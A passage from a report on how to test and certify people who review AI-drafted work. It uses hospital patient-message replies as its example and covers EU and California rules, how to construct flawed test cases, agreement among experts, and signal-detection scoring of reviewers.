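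Kaplan does not settle how to keep such exams standardised. If each candidate works with a live AI tool, one may get a draft with an obvious error and another a draft with a subtle error or none. Examiners could avoid this by giving everyone the same stored drafts, but they would then learn less about how candidates work with the tool. They would also need to report results for the four abilities separately. Otherwise, a candidate who writes excellent instructions for an AI tool could pass while missing most of its mistakes.

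Translators have been correcting machine output for longer than most professions, and they have an international standard for it, ISO 18587, published in 2017. It covers "post-editing", in which a person corrects a machine translation until it is comparable to a human one. The standard requires post-editors to have certain competences, including knowledge of both languages and of the subject. They can show these with a suitable degree, or with two or five years of professional experience, depending on their degree. This combines what this report calls ordinary qualification and practice-based competence. A translator can meet the standard without anyone measuring how many machine errors she catches, whereas airport screeners, for example, have to find threats in X-ray images as part of their certification.

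### What the EU AI Act requires

In Europe, the law will soon require some employers to choose competent people to oversee AI. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from *deployers*, who use them at work. A hospital that uses an AI drafting tool is a deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, softened one of the Act's duties and postponed several others.

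Article 26(2) comes closest to requiring a qualified reviewer. A deployer of a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* takes its wording from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which shows that the Omnibus did not change this sentence. The sentence doesn't define competence, name an exam or set the share of errors an overseer should catch. A hospital could cite a physician's licence, an afternoon's training or a high score on a detection test, with no indication in the sentence of which would be enough.

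Article 14, as adopted in 2024, is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A provider might meet much of this with clear instructions, an on-screen warning and a button for rejecting a draft. These let a reviewer stop an error, but she still has to notice it. Participants in the programming experiment also had a warning, and they still failed to fix most of the silent defects.

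These two articles do not apply yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also told the European Commission to have guidance and other support in place in time, so the Commission may give more detail on competence before the duties begin. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where sector rules already protect people well enough to relax some of the Act's requirements for AI in products. It may relax Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26.

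The hospital's drafting tool may not count as high-risk. The Omnibus narrows what counts as a safety component, and its explanatory text excludes AI intended only for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency. A tool that only saves clinicians typing could fit that description. A tool that is itself a medical device might still be high-risk, and a message drafter that suggests treatments could be a borderline case.

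Article 4, by contrast, covers providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. The Omnibus lightened its "AI literacy" duty. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new article adds that this duty "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". A hospital can now comply by offering suitable training, and staff don't have to pass a test afterwards.

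The change may matter less for catching errors than it seems. Literacy in this sense is largely knowledge about AI, and participants in the programming experiment who had more experience with AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects. A stricter Article 4 would probably have led to more certificates like Generative AI Foundations, but it isn't clear that it would have produced better reviewers.

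There is a reasonable case for leaving competence undefined. The Act covers recruiters, bank staff and radiologists, and no single test would suit them all. Compulsory exams would also be a heavy cost for small firms, which was one of the European Union's reasons for relaxing Article 4. But without a definition, employers decide what competence means, and they have an interest in deciding that their current staff already have it. Requiring employers to record how they reached that judgement would be cheaper than an exam and would give inspectors something to check.

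The Act could regulate how a reviewers' exam is marked more closely than the skill it tests. Kaplan notes that AI systems used to evaluate learning outcomes are high-risk under Annex III. A certifying body that used AI to mark its exam could therefore face detailed duties over its marking software from December 2027, while the hospital would still be free to appoint reviewers who had never taken the exam.

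### California's register of AI auditors

California passed a law in September 2026 that might seem to cover reviewers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out certain AI audits.

The definitions exclude the hospital's nurse. An AI auditor is a person or firm that assesses "an AI system or model on behalf of a third party", and the audits examine the controls and processes around an AI system that are needed to comply with state law. The nurse assesses an output when she checks whether a reply is safe for one patient, and she does this as part of her employer's own work.

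Even auditors can register under the law without holding a certificate or passing an exam, though they must list any relevant certificates they have. An audit firm must make sure that the people on each job "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, so one member could lack some of them if the team as a whole has them. The register will carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. The agency in charge can adopt further standards of competence, so it could still require an exam later.

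One useful provision of the law requires auditors who make claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods to describe the basis for those claims. ASTQB's 99% figure would be easier to judge if sellers of reviewing certificates had to do the same.

California's other measures also concern systems. SB 813 deals with independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems and models, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects more rules to follow and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit" in an MLex article (2026). If she is right, demand for certificates like the AAIA will probably grow, and hospitals will see more of them on applicants' CVs.

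An audit could still cover the hospital's reviewers indirectly. California exempts AI-generated health messages from its disclaimer requirement if a provider reviews them, so an auditor might check the hospital's policy, training records and approval log to see how it makes sure this happens. Without a set of drafts known to be flawed, though, the auditor would have trouble finding out whether the nurse who approved the messages could tell a bad draft from a good one.

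## Choosing the errors and building the test cases

A hospital that wants to test its reviewers needs a set of drafts whose flaws it already knows. In *Appropriately Assessing X-Ray Screening Competency*, a presentation on certifying airport screeners, Groshev (2017) advises test designers to work out what task the person has to accomplish before they consider reliability, validity and the pass mark. The reviewers' task is to stop harmful replies from reaching patients, so the hospital should ask, for each kind of error, how often the drafting tool makes it, how badly it could hurt someone, and whether a reviewer could find it with the information on her screen.

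The hospital can learn how often each kind of error occurs from its own past drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used messages from Stanford Health Care to build a list of 59 error codes, ranging from the wrong patient's name to missing advice on when to seek help. A physician then read 100 drafts and found errors in 57. Of these, 54 had a clinical reasoning error and 16 had a communication problem. Half of the 100 drafts were in the sample only because an AI checker had flagged them, so the 57% is not a base rate, and no second physician reviewed the judgements. But the mix of errors is a good reason to devote most of a test to clinical content and little of it to tone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes an earlier study of eye-clinic messages, where the inappropriate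 replies also mostly had problems of content, either a bad recommendation or wrong or missing information.

AI drafts also often contain unnecessary details, according to C4TBH's *ai drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. The hospital has to decide whether a true but unnecessary paragraph counts as a flaw, or candidates will lose marks over differences of taste. A workable rule is to count a draft as flawed only if sending it unchanged could mislead or harm the patient.

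The test should not include errors that reviewers could catch only with information they would not have at work. A national certificate also cannot cover everything that matters locally. Chen and colleagues found that AI checkers often missed breaches of a department's working rules, some of which were unwritten. A hospital would have to test its reviewers on those rules itself.

### A working list of errors

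| Error | Example in a reply to a patient | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Cites a guideline that does not exist | Look up the guideline |
| Wrong figure | Gives a child twice the right dose | Recalculate the dose from the child's weight |
| Omission | Leaves out when to seek urgent care | Work out what a good reply would contain |
| Unsupported conclusion | Cites a real trial in young adults as proof that a drug is safe at 80 | Read the trial and compare it with the claim |
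| Sound reasoning from a false premise | Suggests ibuprofen as if the patient took no other medicines | Check the premise against the record |

Invented sources and unsupported conclusions need separate test cases, because a reviewer who confirms that a paper exists may stop there. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), a protocol for testing how well AI systems judge scientific results, describes a course exercise in which students check first that a cited paper is real and then that it supports the claim.

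Lavinda also gives an example of sound reasoning from a false premise. She showed ChatGPT a report of a student chemistry experiment in which she had changed the amount of the starting material from 2.75 millilitres to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted the altered amount, worked out that another ingredient would now run out first, and reported a believable yield of 51.2%. The calculation was consistent with the figures it was given, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved it.

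Omissions are hard to catch because every sentence in the draft may be true. Chen and colleagues note that to find them, busy clinicians have to go beyond the patient's question and run through their own checklist. They also used an AI checker to compare drafts that clinicians had used with drafts they had discarded. The used drafts had far fewer errors overall, but they were slightly more likely to miss an escalation to urgent care or leave out safety advice. This is weak evidence, because the differences were about one percentage point or less, which is at most one or two of the 132 used drafts.

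Senior radiologists in the Wenzhou study found omissions somewhat more often than additions, but a reader could detect those omissions from the wording of the report. A reply that leaves out urgent advice may contain no such clue.

### Natural errors and seeded ones

A natural error is one the drafting tool made by itself. Natural errors are the most realistic test material, but they take a long time to collect. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error, the hospital would have to check about 1,500 drafts to find 30 flawed ones. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every draft, that would take 500 hours of clinician time.

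Some ways of finding errors take less work, but each distorts the sample. If the hospital takes drafts that clinicians corrected before sending, it will probably collect the errors that are easier to catch. If it uses an AI checker to select suspicious drafts, it will miss the errors the checker doesn't detect. Chen and colleagues reduced this second problem by drawing half of their 100 drafts from those the checker had not flagged.

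Test designers can avoid most of the searching for natural errors by planting their own. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a theoretical paper on preserving people's ability to check automated work, recommends this where natural errors are too rare, and notes that software testers have long planted faults in programs. The designer knows where each planted error is and can produce as many of each kind as the test needs. Gan and Gan add that such a test measures detection only of the kinds planted. For example, a nurse who catches every wrong dose may still miss an invented guideline.

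Planting an error in a draft may also leave signs of editing. An editor who doubles a dose in milligrams may forget that the draft repeats it in millilitres, or may write a new sentence in a plainer style than the AI's. Candidates can then score well by noticing the edit, much as unrealistic planted images can make airport screening look easier than it is. One way to avoid this is to have the drafting tool make the error. If the hospital removes warfarin from the record before the tool reads it, the tool may well recommend ibuprofen in its usual fluent style. The candidate then sees the draft beside the full record.

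A simple check is to show altered and unaltered drafts, without the patients' records, to people with no medical training. If they can pick out the altered ones, the errors are either too obvious or badly disguised. The hospital should also include some natural errors. If candidates catch 80% of the seeded wrong doses but only 40% of the natural ones, the seeded cases are too easy and the score will overstate what reviewers catch on the ward.

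### Matched pairs

When a candidate flags a flawed draft, even a realistic one, the examiner cannot tell why. Lavinda's protocol therefore pairs a verified case with a second version that differs in exactly one fact. She tried it in six conversations with ChatGPT, one about a sound chemistry report and five about altered versions. ChatGPT detected three of the five errors when she asked for a routine evaluation. When she then told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, it detected the other two, but it also raised speculative doubts about the sound report. Without the sound version, the second prompt would have looked like a pure improvement. She ran each case once and did not test any people, so the trial demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about how often people or ChatGPT detect errors.

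With people, different candidates have to see the two versions, because anyone who had read one would recognise the other. Suppose 16 of 20 candidates flag a flawed reply, but 9 of another 20 flag the sound version. Many of the 16 were probably objecting to something other than the planted error. The hospital can make this comparison for each pair if it assigns versions at random and gives everyone a mixture of flawed and sound cases.

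Changing only one fact is harder than it sounds. Lavinda acknowledges that she changed something else too in three of her five altered reports. In one, she reduced the volume of an ingredient and changed its description, and the new volume and description did not quite match. A reader could have noticed the mismatch without noticing the intended error.

For errors that depend on the patient, the hospital can keep the same draft and change the patient's record. The same ibuprofen reply is dangerous for a woman who takes warfarin and reasonable for one who has no condition or medicine that rules it out. Candidates then can't tell from the wording whether the draft is wrong.

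Each case also needs an answer card that records the flaw, the evidence for it and the acceptable corrections. Detection and repair should have separate entries. When ChatGPT eventually pointed out the mistaken litres, it kept its yield of 51.2%, although the right figure for the corrected amount was about 55.5%. The card should also list reasonable queries that do not count as false alarms. Lavinda considered ChatGPT's request for more detailed measurements of the sound sample legitimate, but not its suggestion that the product was suspiciously pure.

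### Deciding which cases are flawed

The experts who adjudicate the cases should work separately, without knowing which cases contain seeded errors. They also need to check each claim against the patient's record and current guidance. Reading the draft is not enough, since physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed about two thirds of the errors. If two such physicians read a flawed draft and their misses were unrelated, both would approve it about 44% of the time, and the hospital would record a flawed case as sound.

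Test builders in other fields already work at this level of detail. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 professional tasks that Google DeepMind uses to test AI systems. Expert writers spent three to eight hours on each task, and a second expert with the same kind of job reviewed it. For almost every marking point, the writer also recorded why the expected answer is right and where to find the evidence. A reply to a patient is much shorter than these tasks, but the written justification is worth copying because it lets a later adjudicator see what the first one relied on.

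Sound cases can be harder to settle than flawed ones. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) had three radiologists mark corrections in X-ray reports. More than one radiologist agreed on only 74 of 369 corrections (20%) to the AI-written reports, and on 15% of corrections to the original reports. Somebody will object to almost any document, so the hospital needs a rule for what counts as a flaw before adjudication starts.

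Adjudicators should also be able to decline a case outside their field. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients. One, a gastroenterologist, declined to say which was better in 22 of 41 scenarios, most of which had nothing to do with digestive disease. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers counted only the scenarios where he chose.

### How often experts disagree, and the ceiling this sets

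*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since nearly every case had two graders, a physician marked against a colleague's opinions would score about 77.5%. If the hospital used one physician's opinions as its answer key and set the pass mark at 80%, it would fail physicians as good as the one who supplied the key.

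Even 77.5% overstates agreement. The physicians judged that criteria were met 77% of the time, and two people who said yes that often at random would agree on about 65% of cases. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this, is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Here it would be roughly 0.36. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all cases have the same status, as *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) points out, so the hospital should look at both kappa and the percentage agreement.

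Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on how narrow the question is. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on tasks from many occupations, experts who compared whole pieces of work agreed 71% of the time, even though a comparison took over an hour on average. Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed on whether an AI answer was correct for 80% to 89% of answers, depending on the model, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.66. Physicians in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) judged individual points in AI answers, and each matched a reference drawn from colleagues' judgements 92% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.81. They agreed least about whether an answer had applied its evidence properly, which suggests that unsupported conclusions will be among the harder errors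 to adjudicate.

Singh and colleagues report 99.8% agreement between experts, the highest of these figures. Their marking points state the expected value, so a grader mostly checks whether the work contains it. This removes argument during marking but doesn't prove that the expected value is right, which the task's writer and second reviewer have already judged.

In *VADE* (2026), an AI judge and human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of individual points in finance and law answers but on only 81.7% of whole answers, because a disagreement over one point can change the overall verdict. This is a reason to ask adjudicators about a specific claim in a draft, and to ask candidates to name the flaw they found.

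When adjudicators disagree, the hospital should first look for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. Medical uncertainty made no difference, as physicians split on 13.4% of those cases. Adding a medication list may therefore resolve a disagreement, and questions on which medicine has no firm answer can stay in the test. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so many disputes will remain.

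A third adjudicator can break a tie, but a candidate who sides with the minority still agrees with a qualified physician. A certification test is fairer if it scores only the cases on which adjudicators agree after discussion. That removes most of the ceiling, but it also leaves out borderline drafts, which are part of the job. The hospital could include a few contested drafts, unscored, to see whether a candidate's answers fall within the range of expert opinion.

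Experts are poor judges of how difficult a case is. Physicians in the German study barely agreed on the difficulty of the questions; their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The hospital will learn more by trying the cases on a group of clinicians first. A small trial can also mislead, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with the timetable task that almost nobody fixed.

### Work that no available expert can judge

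Some AI-generated work is too difficult for any expert the hospital can call on to judge. The hospital may still be able to establish an answer without relying on anyone's opinion, and recomputation is the most widely useful method. In Lavinda's chemistry case, the starting materials could yield at most 3.97 grams of product, so a report of 4.80 grams needed an explanation, whatever a chemist thought of the write-up. Doses, dates and unit conversions in a reply to a patient can be checked the same way. Recomputation can't show whether the tool calculated the right thing, so it has to start from verified inputs.

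In mathematics and some software, a formal proof can serve as the answer key. A computer program checks that every step follows from the stated assumptions, so nobody has to follow the whole argument. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. Few documents in other fields can be formalized this way.

Later outcomes can settle other cases. If a patient with a sore calf turned out to have a blood clot, the hospital knows that the AI's draft should have allowed for one. Adjudicators should use the outcome to establish the diagnosis, then judge the reply on the information available at the time, because a patient can come to harm after a reasonable reply or escape it after a careless one.

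The hospital can also get test cases from stronger experts. For example, a transplant specialist could settle cases that general physicians cannot, and the hospital could test general physicians on those cases. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people can detect errors in work they could not have produced. It is less convincing evidence about work that is too hard even for the specialists, because the errors there may be of a different kind.

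Sometimes none of these substitutes exists. Nobody can yet verify a forecast of how a new drug will affect patients over 20 years, or a judgement about which of two untried treatments is better. A designer can still plant an error in such a document, for example by altering a figure that the AI copied correctly from a source, and count how many candidates find it. But the designer can't measure the false-alarm rate, because a candidate who objects to another passage may be right. A certificate could cover the checkable parts of this work, such as its citations and arithmetic, if it stated that limit plainly.

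### Flawed share, time, tools and security

A realistic share of flawed cases would make the test nearly useless. If one draft in 50 is flawed, a test of 30 drafts will more often than not contain no flaws. Test designers therefore have to make far more of the drafts flawed, perhaps a third or a half. But candidates who see many errors are likely to become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary shift. The hospital can limit this by keeping the share secret and varying it between versions of the test, so that candidates can't work out how many flaws are left.

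The time limit should be close to what reviewers have at work. A very short limit tests speed and discourages people from looking things up. If the hospital sets one limit for the whole set of drafts, candidates also have to decide which drafts to check more closely, as they do on the ward. Gan and Gan advise recording how long the decision takes when an answer is useful only if it arrives in time.

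They also advise testing people both with their usual AI checker and without it, in case it fails. The hospital can score the checker alone on the same cases to see whether people make good use of it. Some flawed drafts should be ones the checker has passed, to expose automation bias. Every candidate should see the same stored output from the checker, since a live tool might help one person more than another. With or without the checker, candidates should have the patient's record and the reference works they would use on the ward.

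Leaks are a particular problem for detection tests, because a candidate who already knows where the flaw is doesn't have to find it. Singh and colleagues keep their 200 tasks private and publish ten others with full marking instructions. A certifying body could do the same, so that candidates know what to expect without seeing live cases. Matched pairs also offer some protection, because candidates who hear that the knee reply is flawed will be misled if they receive the sound version. If the test allows AI tools, leaked cases may also end up in an AI model's training data. The hospital will need spare cases anyway, because changes in medical guidance make old ones out of date.

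### Three sample cases for the hospital

These cases are invented, and clinicians would have to adjudicate them before use.

| | Sore knee | Child's fever | Heartburn on the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A woman of 52 asks what she can take for a sore knee | A father asks how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) to give his four-year-old son | A man of 61 wants a stronger antacid for heartburn that comes on when he climbs stairs |
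| Flawed version | The draft suggests ibuprofen and her record lists warfarin | The draft gives 480 mg per dose and the boy weighs 18 kg | The draft suggests an antacid and less spicy food |
| Sound version | The draft is the same and nothing in her record rules out ibuprofen | The draft gives 240 mg per dose | The draft adds that the pain could come from his heart and that he needs urgent assessment |
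| Type of error | Sound reasoning from a false premise | Wrong figure | Omission |
| Basis for the answer | A known drug interaction | Recalculation at 10 to 15 mg per kg | Agreement between adjudicators |
| What counts as a hit | Names the warfarin | Says the dose is too high for his weight | Says the pain may be cardiac and needs urgent attention |

The knee case tests whether candidates open the record. Candidates who read only the draft cannot tell the two versions apart, however much pharmacology they know. Rejecting the flawed version only for its tone does not count as a hit.

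In the fever case, the usual range for a boy of 18 kg is 180 to 270 mg, so the flawed dose is nearly twice the maximum. If the draft also gives the dose in millilitres, the designer has to change both figures. The sound version is useful too, because a candidate who flags its 240 mg dose as too high or too low probably hasn't done the calculation.

The heartburn case depends most on expert opinion, so it needs the most adjudicators. If they disagree over whether the patient should call an ambulance or see a doctor the same day, the answer card should accept either. The flawed version is one sentence shorter. To stop candidates from using length as a clue, the designer could replace the missing warning with harmless advice, such as not lying down straight after a meal.

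## Scoring how well a reviewer separates sound from flawed work

Suppose two candidates, A and B, take the hospital's test. A flags 90% of the flawed drafts and 40% of the sound ones. B flags 70% of the flawed drafts and 10% of the sound ones. If the hospital ranks candidates by hit rate, the share of flawed drafts they flag, A ranks above B. But a third candidate who flags every draft without reading it would rank above both, with a hit rate of 100%.

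Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, object to judging airport screeners by hit rate. For example, they say that on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many screeners called a bag dangerous at the smallest doubt. Hits and false alarms both rose, while the screeners' ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones stayed about the same.

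### Deriving d′ and the criterion

The formulas for sensitivity and the criterion come from signal detection theory, which describes how observers pick out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that every draft arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who flags the draft if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion levels for sound drafts form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Those for flawed drafts form a second curve of the same width, centred further to the right. The distance between the two centres is d′, the reviewer's sensitivity.

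Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the hospital can use the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to calculate the distance. It needs a function called z, which turns a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets calculate z with a function such as NORM.S.INV.

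Call the reviewer's threshold k. Her false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve to the right of k. Because the curve is symmetrical, this equals the share to the left of −k, so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. The flawed curve sits d′ further to the right, so z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Psychologists usually measure the criterion, c, from the midpoint between the two curves, which makes c = k − d′/2. Adding the two equations gives z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) = d′ − 2k, and therefore:

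c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards flagging, and a positive c that she leans towards approving.

For A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is −0.51. For B, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.81 and c is +0.38. The table also shows what would happen on the ward if A and B kept these rates over 1,000 drafts, 20 of them flawed.

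| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.81 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.38 |
| Flawed drafts caught, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Sound drafts wrongly flagged, out of 980 | 392 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 13% |

The formula doesn't work when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to the number of flags and one case to the number of drafts before calculating each rate. On a test with 20 flawed and 20 sound drafts, the candidate who rejects everything then has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 20.5/21, so her d′ is 0. A perfect candidate gets 3.96, but would get 3.38 on a test with ten drafts of each kind, so the hospital shouldn't compare scores from tests of different lengths without allowing for this. A d′ from a short test also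 has a large sampling error.

### Why an employer might still prefer A's criterion

B is the better judge of drafts, meaning that he would do better than A if they were equally cautious. If B lowered his threshold for flagging drafts until he caught 90% of flawed ones, as A does, the model predicts that he would wrongly flag 30% of sound ones, while A wrongly flags 40%. If A raised her threshold until she wrongly flagged only 10% of sound drafts, as B does, it predicts that she would catch 60% of flawed ones, while B catches 70%.

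But the hospital may have to choose between them as they are. A catches four more flawed drafts per 1,000 and raises 294 more false alarms. If a colleague needs five minutes to clear each false alarm, that is about 25 hours of work, or six hours for each additional error caught. The extra work could be worthwhile if the four errors are overlooked heart attacks, but not if they are out-of-date opening hours. A is the better choice if a missed flaw does more than about 74 times as much harm as a false alarm.

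False alarms and misses can differ greatly in the harm they do. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* makes this point about software that checks pills, where a false alarm may be a minor disruption but a miss could lead to a dispensing error. It therefore makes sense for the software to flag pills readily.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to calculate the best criterion from the base rate, the observer's sensitivity, and the ratio of harms and benefits. If one draft in 50 is flawed, A's criterion is best for someone of her ability when a miss does about 108 times as much harm as a false alarm, and B's is best for someone of his when the ratio is about 25. A hospital that put the ratio at 50 would want A to flag fewer drafts and B to flag more.

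Whether A's extra hits outweigh her extra false alarms depends heavily on the base rate of flawed drafts. On a test where half the drafts are flawed, they would if a miss were more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A candidate may therefore have good reason to use a different criterion on the test than on the ward.

In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) suggest that scientists use signal detection theory to decide how far social and moral values should change the amount of evidence they require. The same reasoning suggests that the hospital should set the criterion, because setting it means weighing patients' safety against staff time. The hospital could then certify B for his sensitivity and ask him to flag more drafts. The hospital would have to test whether he could do this on request.

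### What can move the criterion

There is some evidence that AI advice changes people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that included misleading ones. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to call a theme present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without help, depending on what came with the recommendation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

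People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion, c, was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. That conclusion is rather strong, since the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, and each judged only ten sets in each phase of the experiment. The result is still a reason for the hospital to report d′ and c separately, and to measure both with the AI tools that reviewers will use.

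Overall accuracy can fall for the same reason. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked restaurant recommendations written as if by another AI, with increasingly detailed accounts of how that AI had supposedly checked them. In the version where the reviews weren't labelled by restaurant, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed one. The hit rate stayed at 99% or above, while the false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. d′ changed little, from 2.42 to 2.68, but c fell from −0.94 to −1.58.

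The checkers were AI models, so the result doesn't show that people become more suspicious when they read detailed accounts. The checkers could also always see the evidence against each wrong recommendation, and with hit rates so close to 100%, the exact d′ depends partly on the correction for extreme rates. Still, somebody who saw only the fall from 80% to 70% might have looked for a more capable checker, when the problem was that the checker rejected too much.

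### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

Yes-or-no answers show a reviewer's performance at one threshold. If she also rates her confidence, the hospital can estimate how she would perform at other thresholds. Suppose B rates 50 flawed and 50 sound drafts on a four-point scale.

| B's rating | Flawed drafts | Sound drafts | Hit rate if he flags at this rating or a more suspicious one | False-alarm rate |
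|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly flawed | 20 | 1 | 40% | 2% |
| Probably flawed | 15 | 4 | 70% | 10% |
| Probably sound | 10 | 10 | 90% | 30% |
| Certainly sound | 5 | 35 | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows B's usual practice. If he flagged only drafts he was certain about, he would catch 40% of the flawed ones with hardly any false alarms. A graph of these hit rates against the false-alarm rates is called a *receiver operating characteristic* or ROC curve. For a reviewer who guesses, it is a diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right. The better the reviewer, the more the curve bulges towards the top left, where every flawed draft is caught without a false alarm.

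The area under the curve sums up performance at all thresholds. It equals the chance that the reviewer is more suspicious of a randomly chosen flawed draft than of a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For B, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.87, and the smooth curve from the bell-curve model gives 0.90. The same model gives 0.86 for A.

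### When the two curves are not equally wide

The formula for d′ assumes that the bell curves for sound and flawed drafts have the same width (equal variance). This could easily be wrong for AI-drafted replies. Some flaws are glaring and others almost invisible, so a reviewer's suspicion may vary more among flawed drafts than among sound ones.

B's ratings let us check the assumption. If it holds, d′ should be about the same at every threshold, and B's d′ is 1.80 or 1.81 in each of the first three rows. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* describes such a check for individual listeners in a music test, and gives examples of one who passes and one who clearly fails.

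Researchers often plot the z values of hit rates against the z values of false-alarm rates. The line has a slope of 1 if the curves for sound and flawed cases are equally wide, and a shallower slope if the curve for flawed cases is wider. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* reports a median slope of 0.86 in one visual detection experiment. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports a mean slope of 0.54 for people looking for threats in bags.

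An alternative measure, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for the slope, s:

d<sub>a</sub> = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

When s is 1, this is the same as d′. Other slopes can change which reviewer looks better.

| Slope | A's d<sub>a</sub> | B's d<sub>a</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.81 |
| 0.86 | 1.61 | 1.74 |
| 0.54 | 1.77 | 1.51 |

If the slope is below about 0.74, A is the better judge. A shallow slope means that some flawed drafts arouse hardly any suspicion, so a reviewer can catch them only by accepting many false alarms. A's 40% is then less damning than d′ makes it seem. The conclusion that B discriminates better therefore assumes a steeper slope, and the hospital needs to check that assumption before it ranks candidates by d′.

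Hofer and Schwaninger recommend reporting a measure called A′ beside d′. It needs only the two rates and makes no explicit assumption about bell curves:

A′ = 0.5 + [(H − F)(1 + H − F)] / [4H(1 − F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, and the formula applies when H is at least as large as F. A scores 0.85 and B 0.88. But Hofer and Schwaninger acknowledge that A′ isn't fully independent of the criterion, and *Detection measures for visual inspection* found that both A′ and d′ predicted too many hits or too few false alarms when people became more willing to flag.

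The two studies also disagree about what should replace d′. In *Detection measures for visual inspection*, the z values lay roughly on a straight line, which supports d<sub>a</sub>. However, the paper warns against always assuming a slope of 0.5 to 0.6, especially for inexperienced screeners or difficult items. Hofer and Schwaninger used tests taken by 62 people before and after training, and found that two straight lines fitted the results better than the smooth curve of the bell-curve model. A slope measured on airport X-rays may also not apply to written replies.

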